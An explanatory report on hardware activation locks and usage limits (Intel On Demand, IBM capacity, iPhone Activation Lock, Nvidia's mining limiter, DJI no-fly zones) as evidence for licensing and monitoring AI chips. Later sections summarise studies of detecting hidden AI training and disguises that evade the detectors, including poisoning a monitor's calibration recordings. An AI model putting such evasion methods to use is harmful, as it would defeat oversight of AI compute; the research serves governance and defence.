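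Lenovo's procedure for moving functions is meant for customers whose processor has failed. The customer enters the identity numbers of the old and replacement processors on Lenovo's website, selects the functions and downloads a new key. No step disables anything in the old processor. If that processor still worked, the customer would apparently have the functions on both, and Lenovo would have to notice this from its records.

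Even if a withdrawal command had existed, an owner could have blocked it like any other "off" signal, because licences reach the processor through the server's software or management controller, and the owner normally controls both. Ending IBM's Elastic scheme on a Power server also depends on the customer, who requests a code and then enters it. IBM's expiring capacity ends without an "off" signal.

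Proposals for AI chips can therefore cite On Demand as good evidence that a major manufacturer shipped data-centre processors that checked a signed licence, made for one individual chip, before switching on part of their circuitry. On Demand is much weaker evidence that a manufacturer, or a government working through one, can stop a chip that its owner wants to keep using. IBM's expiring capacity is better evidence for that, although its customers joined the scheme by choice.

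### The sales record

On Demand was Intel's second attempt at paid unlocking. In 2010 the company launched the Upgrade Service, which charged $50 to upgrade the Pentium G6951, an inexpensive desktop processor. According to TechPowerUp, a hardware news site, the upgrade unlocked an extra megabyte of cache, the processor's fast internal memory, and Hyper-Threading, which lets one core run two sequences of instructions at once. TechRadar has since described the scheme as infamous and widely panned.

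The server version began to appear publicly some years later. According to Fischer's *Intel On Demand*, Linux, the operating system on most servers, added software support in version 5.18 in 2022. The fifth generation of Xeons added storage management to the list of functions. After that, Intel said less and less about the scheme. It archived the public code repository on 10 November 2025, according to TechSpot, and the Linux news site Phoronix later found that most of the related pages had disappeared from Intel's website. HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* reports that the following generation, Xeon 6, does not include On Demand.

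Intel does not appear to have announced the end of the scheme. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative* infers that it ended from the archived code, the missing documents and the company's silence. This inference is reasonable, and the scheme's absence from Xeon 6 is the best evidence for it. An archived repository alone would be weaker evidence, because Intel was closing many open-source projects at the time. Another Tom's Hardware article links these closures to restructuring and cost-cutting across the company.

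Intel had a fair case for On Demand, which let server buyers postpone deciding which features to pay for. A company buying a server has to guess what work it will do over several years, and according to Lenovo's guide, most buyers pay for some capabilities they do not need at first and may never need. Fischer points out that QuickAssist had previously come only with certain processor models, so a customer who later found they wanted it would have had to replace the processor. With On Demand, they could order a key instead. The metered version replaced the one-time purchase with an ongoing charge based on use.

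### Why buyers may have stayed away

Tom's Hardware reports an industry complaint that the circuits were already inside a processor the customer had bought, so paying to activate them felt like paying twice. This closely resembles the complaint from 2010. Whether it was fair depends on pricing. If Intel sold the locked processor for less than it would have charged with everything switched on, the customer paid once, in two parts. But buyers who resent a price can refuse to pay it whether or not it is fair.

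Resentment alone does not prove that the scheme failed because of it. TechRadar states flatly that customers rejected the idea and that cloud companies refused the fees, but no named customer or sales figure supports this. Tom's Hardware more cautiously says it is unclear whether On Demand was ever widely adopted.

A second explanation is that the largest buyers had little use for paid unlocking. TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Data Streaming Accelerator* argues that a fee to enable part of a processor makes little sense for cloud companies that buy on an enormous scale. This is plausible because such a company can negotiate for the exact version it wants and has enough varied work to keep most functions busy, so the freedom to decide later which features to enable is worth less to it than to a small firm. However, this is a commentator's reasoning, and no cloud company has confirmed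 it.

The procedure may also have been too much trouble. An operator with 10,000 two-processor servers would have needed 20,000 keys, each made for one processor, plus a power cycle for every machine and a new key whenever a processor failed. But Lenovo provided command-line tools that a large operator could have automated, and customers who ordered the functions with the server received them already switched on. The complexity therefore probably discouraged upgrades after purchase more than use of the scheme as a whole. This too is an inference, based on the instructions rather than on any known statements from buyers.

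The complaint about paying twice has the most direct evidence, since people in the industry made it. Intel has given none of these explanations itself, and without sales figures outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed.

### Why IBM's scheme lasted

IBM's customers also pay to switch on hardware already in their buildings, yet IBM still sells capacity this way. Its 2025 guide to the practice covers its newest mainframe, and it offers Elastic capacity on Power9 and Power10 servers and continues the practice with the Power11 range. No source directly compares the two companies' results, but IBM's documents suggest some reasons why it still sells capacity this way.

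The most persuasive explanation is that an IBM customer can save money by leaving processors off. IBM bases some of its software charges on the server's total capacity, including temporary capacity, and other suppliers may charge extra as well. According to IT Jungle, a customer who keeps a processor after a trial also has to buy another operating-system licence. A machine with everything switched on could therefore cost more to run every month. The owner of a Xeon made no comparable saving by leaving an accelerator off.

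IBM's customers also benefit from the capacity that stays locked. Inactive cores on a Power server can replace failed ones. Reserved processors in a backup mainframe let a company keep its second site small and still be ready for a disaster, and IBM does not raise its software charges for the backup machine during the emergency.

The two companies also sold different things. An extra core adds capacity for work the server is already doing, so customers can tell from their workload when they need one, and they can try it for a month. An accelerator helps only with certain tasks, and only if the software uses it, so customers considering On Demand had to work out whether their programs would benefit before they had any reason to pay.

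IBM also deals with its customers more directly than Intel did. IBM supplies the server, much of its software and the contract, and a customer signs several agreements before the first temporary upgrade. Intel mostly reached buyers through server makers. A customer who disliked On Demand could also choose AMD processors that run the same software, whereas moving a company's programs off a mainframe can take years. Some IBM customers may put up with locked hardware because they have no convenient alternative, so IBM's success does not necessarily show that customers like it.

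Buyers may avoid an AI chip that needs a licence if they can get a comparable one without a lock. A government could remove that choice within its own territory by making the lock compulsory, but customers elsewhere could still avoid it if they could buy from a supplier outside the rules.

### Commercial failure and technical soundness

The explanations for the end of On Demand concern prices, customers and convenience. They include no claim that anyone forged a licence or switched on an accelerator without paying. A scheme with a secure lock can still fail if few people want to buy the locked features, so the end of On Demand is not evidence that signed licences on processors do not work.

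On Demand's record is weak evidence that such locks can resist attack. If few customers used it, few attackers had a reason to study it, and the reward for success would have been faster compression or database queries on one processor. A company or state that wanted thousands of unlicensed AI chips to work would have far more to gain and could spend more on an attack. IBM's longer record shows that permissions for individual machines, automatic expiry and usage reports can operate for years in important computer systems. But it is also weak evidence of resistance to attack, because IBM's customers depend on the company for repairs and software, and a firm caught cheating would risk losing both for the sake of some extra processors.

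The end of On Demand raises the question of what happens to locked chips when the issuer stops supporting them. A one-time licence is stored in the processor, and nothing in the documentation suggests that it needs Intel's continued support, so customers who paid should keep their functions. They would need the seller again only if a processor failed and they needed a key for its replacement. Owners of chips with an operating licence that needs renewal would be much worse off. If the issuer lost interest, ran out of money or closed its servers to save money, every chip designed to stop without a valid licence would do so when its current one ran out, even if its owner had done nothing wrong.

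## What theft figures show about activation locks

There is more public data on activation locks than on Intel's paid features, because victims report stolen phones and police count the reports. Thefts of iPhones fell in several cities after Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013, and phone thefts in London have fallen again since 2024. Other things changed in both periods, so it is hard to say how much of either fall the locks caused.

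### The first figures, 2013 to 2015

In June 2013 a group of officials formed the Secure Our Smartphones Initiative to press phone makers for a "kill switch", a lock that would make a stolen phone useless. Its chairs were Eric Schneiderman, the attorney general of New York State, George Gascón, the district attorney of San Francisco, and Boris Johnson, the mayor of London. In February 2015 they released phone theft figures for their cities, which *Cell phone thefts down sharply in SF, NY, London* reports in the most detail.

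| City | What officials counted | Period | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Robberies of iPhones | 2013 to 2014 | 25% |
| New York | Robberies of all mobile phones | 2013 to 2014 | 16% |
| San Francisco | Robberies of iPhones | 2013 to 2014 | 40% |
| San Francisco | Robberies of all mobile phones | 2013 to 2014 | 27% |
| London | Smartphones stolen from the person | Year before October 2013 to year before October 2014 | 40% |
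| London | Robberies of smartphones, with violence or threats | Same two years | 38% |
| London | Phones stolen, monthly average | Since September 2013 | About 50% |

News reports that smartphone theft in London had halved, such as Fortune's *Those ‘kill switches’ on smartphones are working* (2015), match the last row. That figure must cover a narrower category than all phone thefts. The officials said the halving meant 20,000 fewer victims a year, which implies a starting level of about 40,000, but the Home Office's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2014) puts the number of phones reported stolen in London in 2013 at almost 100,000. The falls of 40% and 38% are easier to interpret because they compare two full years and specify the type of crime.

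Williams reports in *Drop in smartphone thefts after kill-switch introduction* that all robberies and thefts in San Francisco fell by 22% from 2013 to 2014. The 27% fall for smartphones was only slightly larger, while the 40% fall for iPhones was much larger. The 22% includes phone crimes, so it overstates how much other robberies and thefts fell. If half of all robberies and thefts involved smartphones, the other half fell by about 17%. If iPhone thefts would also have fallen by 17% without the lock, that would account for about two fifths of their 40% fall.

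Robberies of iPhones fell faster than phone robberies as a whole in both American cities, so robberies of other brands must have fallen more slowly or risen. CBS News' *Crime data show iPhone "kill switch" curbs thefts* covers an earlier release from the initiative, in June 2014. Schneiderman said then that crimes against people carrying phones without a kill switch had surged, and Samsung phones were among those stolen more often. The difference between brands is evidence that the lock had an effect, since better policing should have protected owners of every brand. It also suggests that some thieves switched to other phones, in which case the lock prevented fewer thefts than the iPhone figures imply. Rising sales of Samsung phones could also explain part of the increase.

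Results elsewhere were weaker. iPhone thefts fell by 11% in Oakland and 17% in Austin but rose by 32% in Seattle, according to police data that the Wall Street Journal collected and 9to5Mac summarised in *Theft-deterrence of Activation Lock lower than expected in some cities*. According to Priezkalns in *Smartphone ‘Kill Switch’ Is No Cure for Crime*, these comparisons cover only the six months after Apple introduced the lock, when owners still had to turn it on themselves. They are still a reason for caution about the figures from the three better-known cities, which came from officials who had campaigned for the lock.

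The choice of starting year also matters. Smartphone robberies in San Francisco fell by 50% between their peak in 2013 and 2017, according to a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Do Kill Switches Deter Cellphone Theft?*. A count that starts from a peak will nearly always show a fall. Smartphone thefts were also unusually high nationally in 2013. *Preventing phone theft and robbery* (Farrell, 2015) quotes an estimate that 3.1 million Americans had a smartphone stolen that year, up from 1.6 million in 2012. General crime in San Francisco also continued to fall, with larceny (theft without force) down 8% between 2015 and 2016, according to police figures carried by MacSurfer.

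### British evaluations

The Home Office and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research organisation that advises governments, measured the lock's effect more carefully, using police records of phone thefts in London from August 2012 to 5 January 2014. They used regression discontinuity, which tests whether a trend changes at a known date. The date they chose was the launch of iOS 7, the iPhone software that introduced Activation Lock. They compared iPhone thefts with thefts of other phones, chiefly Samsung's.

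iPhone thefts rose slightly at first. Apple had launched two new models at the same time, and thefts usually rise when new phones go on sale. Thefts then fell below the earlier trend. By the end of the period, thieves were taking between 3 and 15 fewer iPhones a day than the trend predicted, a statistically significant difference that the researchers did not find for other phones. Police intelligence also indicated that stolen iPhones were fetching less on the black market.

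This effect is much smaller than the officials' percentages suggest. Almost 100,000 phones were stolen a year, or about 270 a day, and slightly more than half of them, about 140 a day, were iPhones. A fall of 3 to 15 iPhone thefts a day is therefore roughly 2 to 11%. The effect may have grown later. The data stop less than four months after the launch, when many owners had not turned on the lock and many thieves had probably not heard of it.

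Policing does not easily explain the result, because the Metropolitan Police started Operation Ringtone in February 2013, seven months before iOS 7, and did not limit it to iPhones. The operation involved more patrols where thieves were active and more work with second-hand dealers. The new models are a more serious difficulty, because if their launch caused thefts to rise, part of the later fall could be the end of that rise. The comparison with Samsung is also imperfect. The Home Office says that Samsung introduced anti-theft features during 2013 too, and if those features worked, the comparison would understate the effect of Apple's lock.

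The Behavioural Insights Team's *Reducing Mobile Phone Theft and Improving Security* (2016), a follow-up published by the Home Office, adds national figures from the Crime Survey for England and Wales. The survey asks people about crimes they have experienced, so it includes thefts never reported to the police. The share of phone owners who had a phone stolen fell from 1.7% in the 2013/14 survey to 1.2% in the next one, the largest fall in recent years. The team thought it likely that better phone security played a significant part, but wrote that it was "not possible to say for certain". The survey has no comparison group, so it cannot show on its own what caused the fall.

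The follow-up's London figures are mixed. Thefts of Apple phones fell from over 1,000 a week in 2014 to 800 in 2015, while thefts of Samsung phones hardly changed, at 318 a week in 2013 and 304 in 2015. Yet Apple's share of all stolen phones rose from 56% to 58.8%. This can happen if thefts of other brands fall faster than Apple thefts, and BlackBerry thefts were declining at the time.

The researchers devised a ratio for these reports that better measures what thieves want. They divided each model's share of thefts in which the thief could have chosen the phone, such as when it was left on a pub table, by its share of thefts in which the thief probably could not, such as when it was inside a stolen car. A model with 12% of the first kind and 10% of the second has a ratio of 12/10 = 1.2, so thieves take it 20% more often than its availability would suggest.

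In the earlier data, the iPhone 5 had the highest ratio of any model. In 2015 an HTC phone ranked first and a Samsung second, but Apple still had the highest ratio of any brand. So two years after the lock was introduced, London's thieves still preferred iPhones to other phones. The lock may have made a stolen iPhone less valuable than before but still worth at least as much as rival phones, some of which had their own locks by then.

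Farrell's article in the peer-reviewed journal *Crime Science* reviews earlier research and does not estimate the lock's effect. Farrell predicted that a lock the owner could reverse would run into the same problems as IMEI blocking: reprogramming, easy resale and export. Operators had been able to share lists of stolen phones internationally for almost twenty years, but a 2012 Canadian industry report found only eight countries where every operator took part and 16 more where some did. The main destinations for smuggled phones did little or no blocking.

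### The California and Minnesota laws

California and Minnesota passed laws on anti-theft features for smartphones, and Consumer Reports (2015) gives 1 July 2015 as the deadline in both. California's law requires a kill switch in smartphones made after that date and sold in the state. The phone industry at first opposed such measures but later changed its position.

The first theft figures all predate the deadline, so they cannot show what these laws achieved. Apple introduced its lock in 2013 and made it a default in autumn 2014. Samsung followed with the Galaxy S5 in April 2014, by Williams' account, and Google then made a lock a standard part of Android. Pressure from officials and the prospect of legislation may have hastened these changes. In 2017 Gascón credited "hard-fought legislation" for making phone theft unprofitable, but his claim was about the whole campaign more than the law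 itself.

The default setting matters because a thief usually can't tell from the outside whether a phone is locked. Suppose an unlocked phone is worth £400 to a thief and a locked one £100 for parts. If half of all owners use the lock, the average stolen phone is worth £250. If 90% use it, the average drops to £130, so even owners who never turned on the lock are safer. The three officials called on every maker to turn on the lock by default, as Apple had done.

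California's law also led makers to include the lock in phones they sold worldwide. A similar law for AI chips could have the same effect if makers preferred to build one version for all customers, but it would have less effect if enough foreign buyers wanted an unlocked version to make a separate product worthwhile.

### What happened to 4,177 stolen iPhones

The early figures count thefts but do not show what happened to the phones afterwards. The Metropolitan Police's *London Calling* reports on a sample of 4,177 iPhones stolen in London in one year, probably 2023, whose details the force gave to Apple. Of these, 70% had Activation Lock enabled and 84% later connected to Apple's network. Of those that connected, 80% did so abroad, most often in Algeria, followed by China.

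Many phones must have been in both groups:

- Locked: 70% of 4,177 is about 2,924 phones.
- Later connected: 84% of 4,177 is about 3,509 phones.
- Together these make 6,433, which is 2,256 more than the number of phones in the sample.

At least 2,256 phones, or 54% of the sample, were therefore both locked and connected to Apple after the theft. The share could be as high as 70% if every locked phone connected. Even at the minimum, about 77% of the locked phones did.

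The police presented these results as evidence of a flaw that was letting criminals profit, but a phone can connect to Apple's network without being usable. If a buyer in Algiers switches on a locked phone, joins a Wi-Fi network and is asked for the previous owner's password, the phone has connected to Apple and may be among the 84%. The connection shows that someone switched the phone on. To find out whether the phone was usable, the police would have needed to know whether Apple's server issued an activation certificate.

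The figures also do not show that the lock kept new users out. About 30% of the phones, or roughly 1,250, had no lock to stop a new user. That share is surprisingly large, since over 90% of Apple's UK users had Find My on in 2025, by Apple's count. The difference in dates may explain some of the gap, and thieves with stolen passcodes may have already removed the lock from some of the phones. The police described the results as their own analysis and said they were working with Apple to understand the data better.

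A regulator that licensed AI chips would have to make the same distinction. A licence request would show that someone had a particular chip and was trying to use it, which could be valuable in itself if the chip had disappeared after export. The regulator would need a record of the licences granted to tell whether the chip could have kept working.

### The agreement of June 2026

The Metropolitan Police can now learn whether attempts to reactivate stolen phones succeed, under a data-sharing agreement with Apple. Police Professional's *Phone theft falls as Met secures agreement with Apple* (2026) dates the announcement to June. The Metropolitan Police's announcement, *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*, says that a "significant number" of phones in a recent sample had not been successfully reactivated, but it doesn't give the sample size or a percentage.

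Sir Mark Rowley, the head of the force, said in an interview that criminals had been getting most stolen phones reactivated a few months earlier because of security flaws, but now succeeded with only a minority, according to a Sky News report carried by the radio station Vibe 107.6. TechRadar's *‘This is going to make a massive difference’* attributes to him the stronger claim that the "vast majority" of phones stolen in recent weeks had not been reset.

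This is more direct evidence about the lock than the earlier sample. However, phones stolen in recent weeks have had little time to reach a buyer abroad, and some may be reactivated later. A fair test would follow phones stolen before and after the change for the same number of months.

Apple's best-documented change was to turn on Stolen Device Protection by default in March 2026, which makes a stolen passcode much less useful. TechRadar also reports that Apple fixed an engineering problem that had let thieves reset phones with illicit software, but the details of the fix are unclear.

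### Why thefts in London fell

Phone thefts and robberies in London fell by 14,000, or 18%, in the twelve months to May 2026 compared with the previous twelve months. The police credit both their own operations and the phone makers. Several features of the figures suggest that policing caused much of the fall.

From January to May 2026, phone thefts and robberies fell by 6,700 across London, or 20.6%. Westminster, the central borough where the police concentrated their efforts, accounted for about 4,500 of that drop, and offences there fell by 45.8%. This implies that offences in the rest of London fell from about 22,700 to 20,500, or by roughly 10%. Apple's lock works the same way in every borough, so a general loss of resale value should have reduced thefts more evenly. Gangs in Westminster may have depended more on resale than thieves elsewhere, but the extra policing is a simpler explanation.

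Other crimes in London also fell in the financial year 2025/26, with vehicle crime down by 13.9% and personal robbery by 13%. Phone locks can't explain the fall in vehicle crime. Theft from the person fell further, by 21.4%, but many of those thefts are phone thefts, so this is not an independent comparison.

The timing supports the same conclusion. The Metropolitan Police's autumn figures, in *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026), show that phone thefts and robberies fell by 12% before Apple changed the default, from 81,439 in 2024 to 71,867 in 2025. From January to August 2026 there were 39,793, down 19% from 49,136 in the same months of 2025.

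Subtracting the figures for January to May leaves about 14,000 offences in June, July and August 2026, 16% fewer than the roughly 16,600 a year earlier. That fall is slightly smaller than in the first five months. If Apple's change had quickly reduced thefts, the fall should have become steeper over the summer, as more people updated their phones and thieves noticed the difference. The counts so far show no clear sign of an additional effect, but thieves may take longer than a few months to respond, and the comparison is harder because there were already fewer offences in the summer of 2025 than in the preceding spring.

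The "four-year low" in the announcement refers to August alone. The police recorded 3,963 offences that month, the fewest for any August since 2022, when there were 3,311.

The case for policing also has a weakness, because individual thieves have run little risk of punishment. Sky News reports that the force identified and dealt with a suspect in 0.9% of thefts from the person in the previous year. It recovered 13,998, or 2.4%, of the 587,498 phones stolen in London between 2017 and February 2024. But operations against the people who buy and export stolen phones may reduce theft more than these rates suggest. One network smuggled up to 40,000 phones to China between 2024 and 2025, which the police estimate was around 40% of the phones stolen in London at the time. Breaking up such a network could reduce demand for stolen phones across the city, as a better lock would.

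### How a locked phone keeps some value

Once a stolen phone leaves Britain, British police have more difficulty recovering it and British networks can no longer block it. Activation Lock still applies, because Apple's server enforces the same rule in every country. But a working phone can be worth more in China than in London, because phones from abroad lack restrictions that the Chinese authorities impose on local models. Smugglers therefore have a reason to buy stolen phones even if they can sell only some of them in working order.

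The police found Snapchat advertisements that offered children up to £380 for stealing an iPhone, with a £100 bonus for stealing ten. At those prices, the buyers must have expected to resell many of the phones intact or to earn a lot from parts.

Stolen phones could be sold for parts from the beginning, even when locked. In 2015 Gascón suggested that thieves might still take locked iPhones because the components could be sold, or because some buyers believed they could defeat the lock. 9to5Mac reported that sellers offered locked phones on eBay, in one case with the owner's details on display. Apple later restricted the use of parts from locked phones, but this has not ended the trade. In October 2026 Sadiq Khan, the mayor of London, was still describing street vendors who unlocked stolen phones or broke them up.

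The owner's credentials can restore a locked phone's full value. The Metropolitan Police report that, as phone security has improved, criminals have increasingly used social engineering to get them. They contact the victim on another device, pose as a trusted organisation and ask for passwords or account details, and some use threats. This shift is indirect evidence that the locks have become harder to defeat, since criminals with an easy technical method would have less need to approach the victim. A stronger lock can therefore expose the owner to further crime after the theft. Any system of operating licences would create a similar incentive to deceive or threaten the people who can approve them.

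### What locks cost honest owners and buyers

A lock can stop an honest person from using or selling a phone. Farrell gives the example of a Canadian company that bought used phones by post. In 2014 it listed prices for 256 models, over $200 for many smartphones, but it would pay for an Apple device only if the seller had removed the iCloud account and turned off Find My. An owner who had forgotten the password would get nothing, and so would someone clearing out a dead relative's belongings. Farrell does not say how many phones the company turned away or what happened to them, so the example shows that locks can harm honest sellers but not how much harm they do.

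Second-hand buyers can also lose money. In the comments under 9to5Mac's article, one reader described people who had bought iPhones without knowing about the lock and were trying to resell them. The same reader had to explain to another buyer how to check a phone before paying. These are anecdotes, but the design creates the risk because an inexperienced buyer may pay before starting setup and discovering the lock. Private buyers and recyclers also often lack the original receipt they need to ask Apple to remove the lock.

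Farrell's own objection to the Canadian company was that it made theft easier. Sellers had to declare that they owned the phone, but the company did not appear to check whether this was true. Its rule about Find My excluded honest sellers who had lost their passwords, while a thief who had obtained the victim's password could meet it and get paid.

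## Makers' limits on how owners use graphics cards, drones and tractors

Phone owners generally want their activation locks to work. But some hardware makers have also restricted what people may do with devices they already own and use, which is closer to what a government would do with an AI chip. From 2021, Nvidia slowed some of its graphics cards when their owners used them to mine cryptocurrency. DJI, a Chinese drone maker, stopped its drones from flying near airports and other sensitive places. In 2022, Russian troops reportedly stole farm machinery from a John Deere dealer in Ukraine and later found that it would not start.

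### Nvidia's limit on mining

Nvidia designs its GeForce graphics cards for video games, but until September 2022 they were also effective for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Miners' computers competed to solve a numerical puzzle by trial and error, and the winners earned new coins. A card's hash rate is the number of attempts it makes per second, usually given in millions (MH/s). During the boom of 2020 and 2021, miners bought so many cards that gamers struggled to find any.

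On 18 February 2021, a week before the RTX 3060 graphics card was due to go on sale, Nvidia announced a limit on its use for mining Ethereum. Wuebbling (2021), in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, explained that the card's driver, the software through which an operating system uses hardware, would detect specific attributes of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate, or mining speed, by about half. Nvidia also announced a separate range of cards for miners, with no display outputs.

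Nvidia said the purpose was to get cards to gamers, but it had commercial reasons too. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, points out that the mining cards sold for higher prices, and that gaming cards bought by miners tend to flood the second-hand market when a boom ends, as they did in 2018. The mining cards were a poor substitute for gaming cards. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* reports 86 MH/s at 320 watts for the fastest mining card, and 98 MH/s at 224 watts for the RTX 3080, a gaming card. Miners therefore had a good reason to keep buying gaming cards and to look for ways around the limit.

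The limit only had to make the RTX 3060 a worse investment. In March 2021 the card could earn a profit of about $5 a day at full speed, so at its list price of $329 it would have paid for itself in about 66 days. At half speed this would have taken roughly twice as long or longer, depending on how much electricity the card still used. This deterrent would be weaker against a government that wanted AI chips for military use, because the government might not care about profit and could make up for the lost speed by acquiring twice as many chips.

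PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'* reports that Nvidia first told the site nobody could hack the software to remove the mining limit. Nvidia then said, more carefully, that users could not remove the limit from the driver, because a "secure handshake" linked the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. The card checked signatures on the driver and firmware, much as a phone does at start-up.

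### How the limit failed

Nvidia itself caused the first failure, within three weeks of the card's release. It published a driver for developers and people testing preview versions of Windows, but left out part of the code for the limit. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) reported on 16 March that the card could mine at full speed with this driver. Nvidia confirmed that the driver contained code meant for internal development and withdrew the driver.

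The card accepted the driver because it had a genuine Nvidia signature. The driver had no expiry date, and Nvidia could not retrieve the copies people had already downloaded. Petrie warned of the same problem with flawed but validly signed firmware. The damage was limited because some of the driver's other checks still worked and large mining operations mostly used Linux, where this driver was no use.

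Nvidia responded with a form of rollback protection. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle* (2021) explains that RTX 3060 cards shipped from mid-May 2021 required a newer driver. The new minimum version, 466.27, had a lower number than the faulty driver, 470.05, because Nvidia numbers its drivers in parallel series. The new cards therefore needed more than a simple comparison of version numbers to reject the faulty driver. The change did not affect cards that people already had.

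Nvidia then extended the limit to new RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. In *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, Wuebbling promised that the limit would not apply to cards already sold, and that the boxes of limited cards would carry the label "Lite Hash Rate", so buyers could know about the limit before buying.

Third-party software gradually undid the limit on most cards. By August 2021 it had restored about 70% of full mining speed, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards*. On 7 May 2022 NiceHash, a mining software company, announced that it could restore full speed on some cards, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround* reported the next day. Several news outlets tested the software, and Cibean's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining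 performance* gives a result of over 110 MH/s for an RTX 3080 Ti that had previously reached about 80. The software still could not unlock two models, which reportedly had a newer version of the limit. Some owners of other cards also saw no improvement, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*.

The limit also had side effects. Criminals distributed malware disguised as tools for removing it. Early in 2022, a hacking group called Lapsus$ threatened to publish a way around the limit unless Nvidia met its terms. An issuer of AI chip licences would be exposed to similar blackmail, with much more at stake.

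On 15 September 2022 Ethereum switched to a system without mining. Four weeks later, TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022) reported that Nvidia had removed the limit in its latest driver without mentioning it in the release notes. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) confirmed this by mining Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency with a nearly identical algorithm. An RTX 3080 Ti ran at 75 MH/s with an older driver and 103 MH/s with the new one. TechPowerUp suggested that Nvidia wanted to sell its remaining stock to miners. PC Gamer found this implausible because mining no longer made money even at the higher speed, and its reasoning seems right.

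Nobody appears to have published sales figures showing whether more cards reached gamers in the meantime. Card prices were falling by early 2022, but so was the value of cryptocurrency, which would have reduced demand from miners anyway. The limit may have been worth having for the fourteen months before NiceHash's announcement, even though miners found ways around it throughout. That can be enough for a maker trying to get through a temporary shortage, but a government restricting AI chips would probably want the restriction to last for the life of the chip.

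The case is also weak evidence against limits built differently. Nvidia put the detection in a driver, which runs on the owner's computer, to protect the supply of a $329 card. A check built into the chip itself might have lasted longer. But the attackers were miners and small software companies, and a state could devote far more resources to breaking a limit.

### Recognising a workload

A lock can recognise a device by its identity number, but a workload, meaning the job the processor is doing, has no such number. The chip or an outside observer has to infer the workload from measurements, and the owner chooses the software that produces those measurements.

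Ethereum mining was a favourable case for this kind of limit. According to Smith, it consists almost entirely of reading memory at random locations, which makes it easy to distinguish from games and even from other heavy computation. Smith never saw the limit slow down anything else. Every miner also had to run the same published algorithm, because the network would have rejected answers from a different one. But the limit applied only to the patterns Nvidia had chosen, and miners could produce some other currencies at full speed.

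A rule for AI chips might forbid large-scale training, in which a model learns from data, but allow inference, the use of a finished model. The two share much of their arithmetic. Inference runs data through the model in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's internal numbers should change, and then an update that changes them. The backward pass needs about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as inference on it. A developer can spread this extra work out or mix it with other work, but cannot train without it.

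Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether ordinary sensor readings can distinguish training from other work. They ran 162 workloads on nine models of Nvidia chip and recorded nine readings once a second, including power draw, temperature and memory use. A program that learned from labelled examples told the two apart with 98.2% accuracy. The researchers then spent five rounds devising disguises for training and improving the detector against them. The improved detector caught every disguise it had already seen, but its detection rate was only 43 to 87% against unfamiliar disguises designed with knowledge of an earlier detector's inner workings.

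Training spread over several chips was easier to detect, at a rate of at least 99.6%, because the traffic between the chips reveals it. This is encouraging for regulators because training the largest models takes thousands of chips.

However, these results assume that the readings are genuine. An owner who controls a chip's software could falsify them or replay readings from permitted work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a sensor around the power supply cables of an Nvidia H200, an AI chip. From five-second recordings, their detector distinguished training, inference and unrelated work with 97% accuracy. They also tested four ways of disguising the work, each on a detector that had seen only the other three. The detector caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time and the fourth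 48 to 88% of the time. An additional rule raised the detection rate for the fourth to at least 98%.

The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69% compared with ordinary training of the whole model. A miner who got around Nvidia's limit recovered the card's full speed, but someone who hides AI training this way loses much of the chip's capacity. A detector can therefore slow forbidden training even when it misses some of it.

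Nvidia's driver checked for one forbidden activity. A monitor can instead learn the patterns of permitted work and flag everything else, which requires no examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested this on an H200 whose operator had declared that it would only run inference or sit idle. The monitor detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

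Such a monitor depends on having recordings that contain only permitted work. Kimpson's scores each five-second stretch by how much it differs from permitted work and flags any stretch above a threshold. To set the threshold, Kimpson took a separate set of 340 recorded stretches and chose the score that 5% of them exceeded. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspector is making these recordings, the training gets high scores, and once it fills 5% of the set, the threshold rises to the level of those scores. In Kimpson's test, adding 18 stretches of training to the 340, about 5% of the new total, made the monitor miss one form of hidden training completely. False alarms did not increase, so the inspector would have had no warning.

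False alarms matter more for a lock than for a monitor, because an automatic lock would interrupt honest customers each time, while an inspector could compare alarms and investigate the suspicious ones. One false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 1,100 an hour across 10,000 chips. That estimate is very rough, since it extrapolates from a single alarm on one chip running a small model. On present evidence, workload recognition seems better suited to choosing which chips to inspect than to stopping them automatically.

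### DJI's no-fly zones

DJI's restriction used satellite positioning to detect whether a drone was in a restricted zone. A drone's location is much easier to measure than what a processor is computing, though Nvidia has since developed software that can report the location of its AI chips. DJI introduced the system, which it calls GEO, in 2013, when there were few rules for consumer drones. According to DJI (2025), it was a voluntary measure to keep people from unintentionally flying near places such as airports, prisons and government buildings.

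On 26 January 2015, a DJI drone crashed in the White House compound. That week, DJI promised an update, which it called mandatory, that would prevent flights within 15.5 miles of downtown Washington and add no-fly zones around more than 10,000 airports (Kedmey, 2015, *Drone maker disables flights over Washington DC after White House crash*). DJI could add restrictions to drones people had already bought, which Nvidia chose not to do with graphics cards it had already sold.

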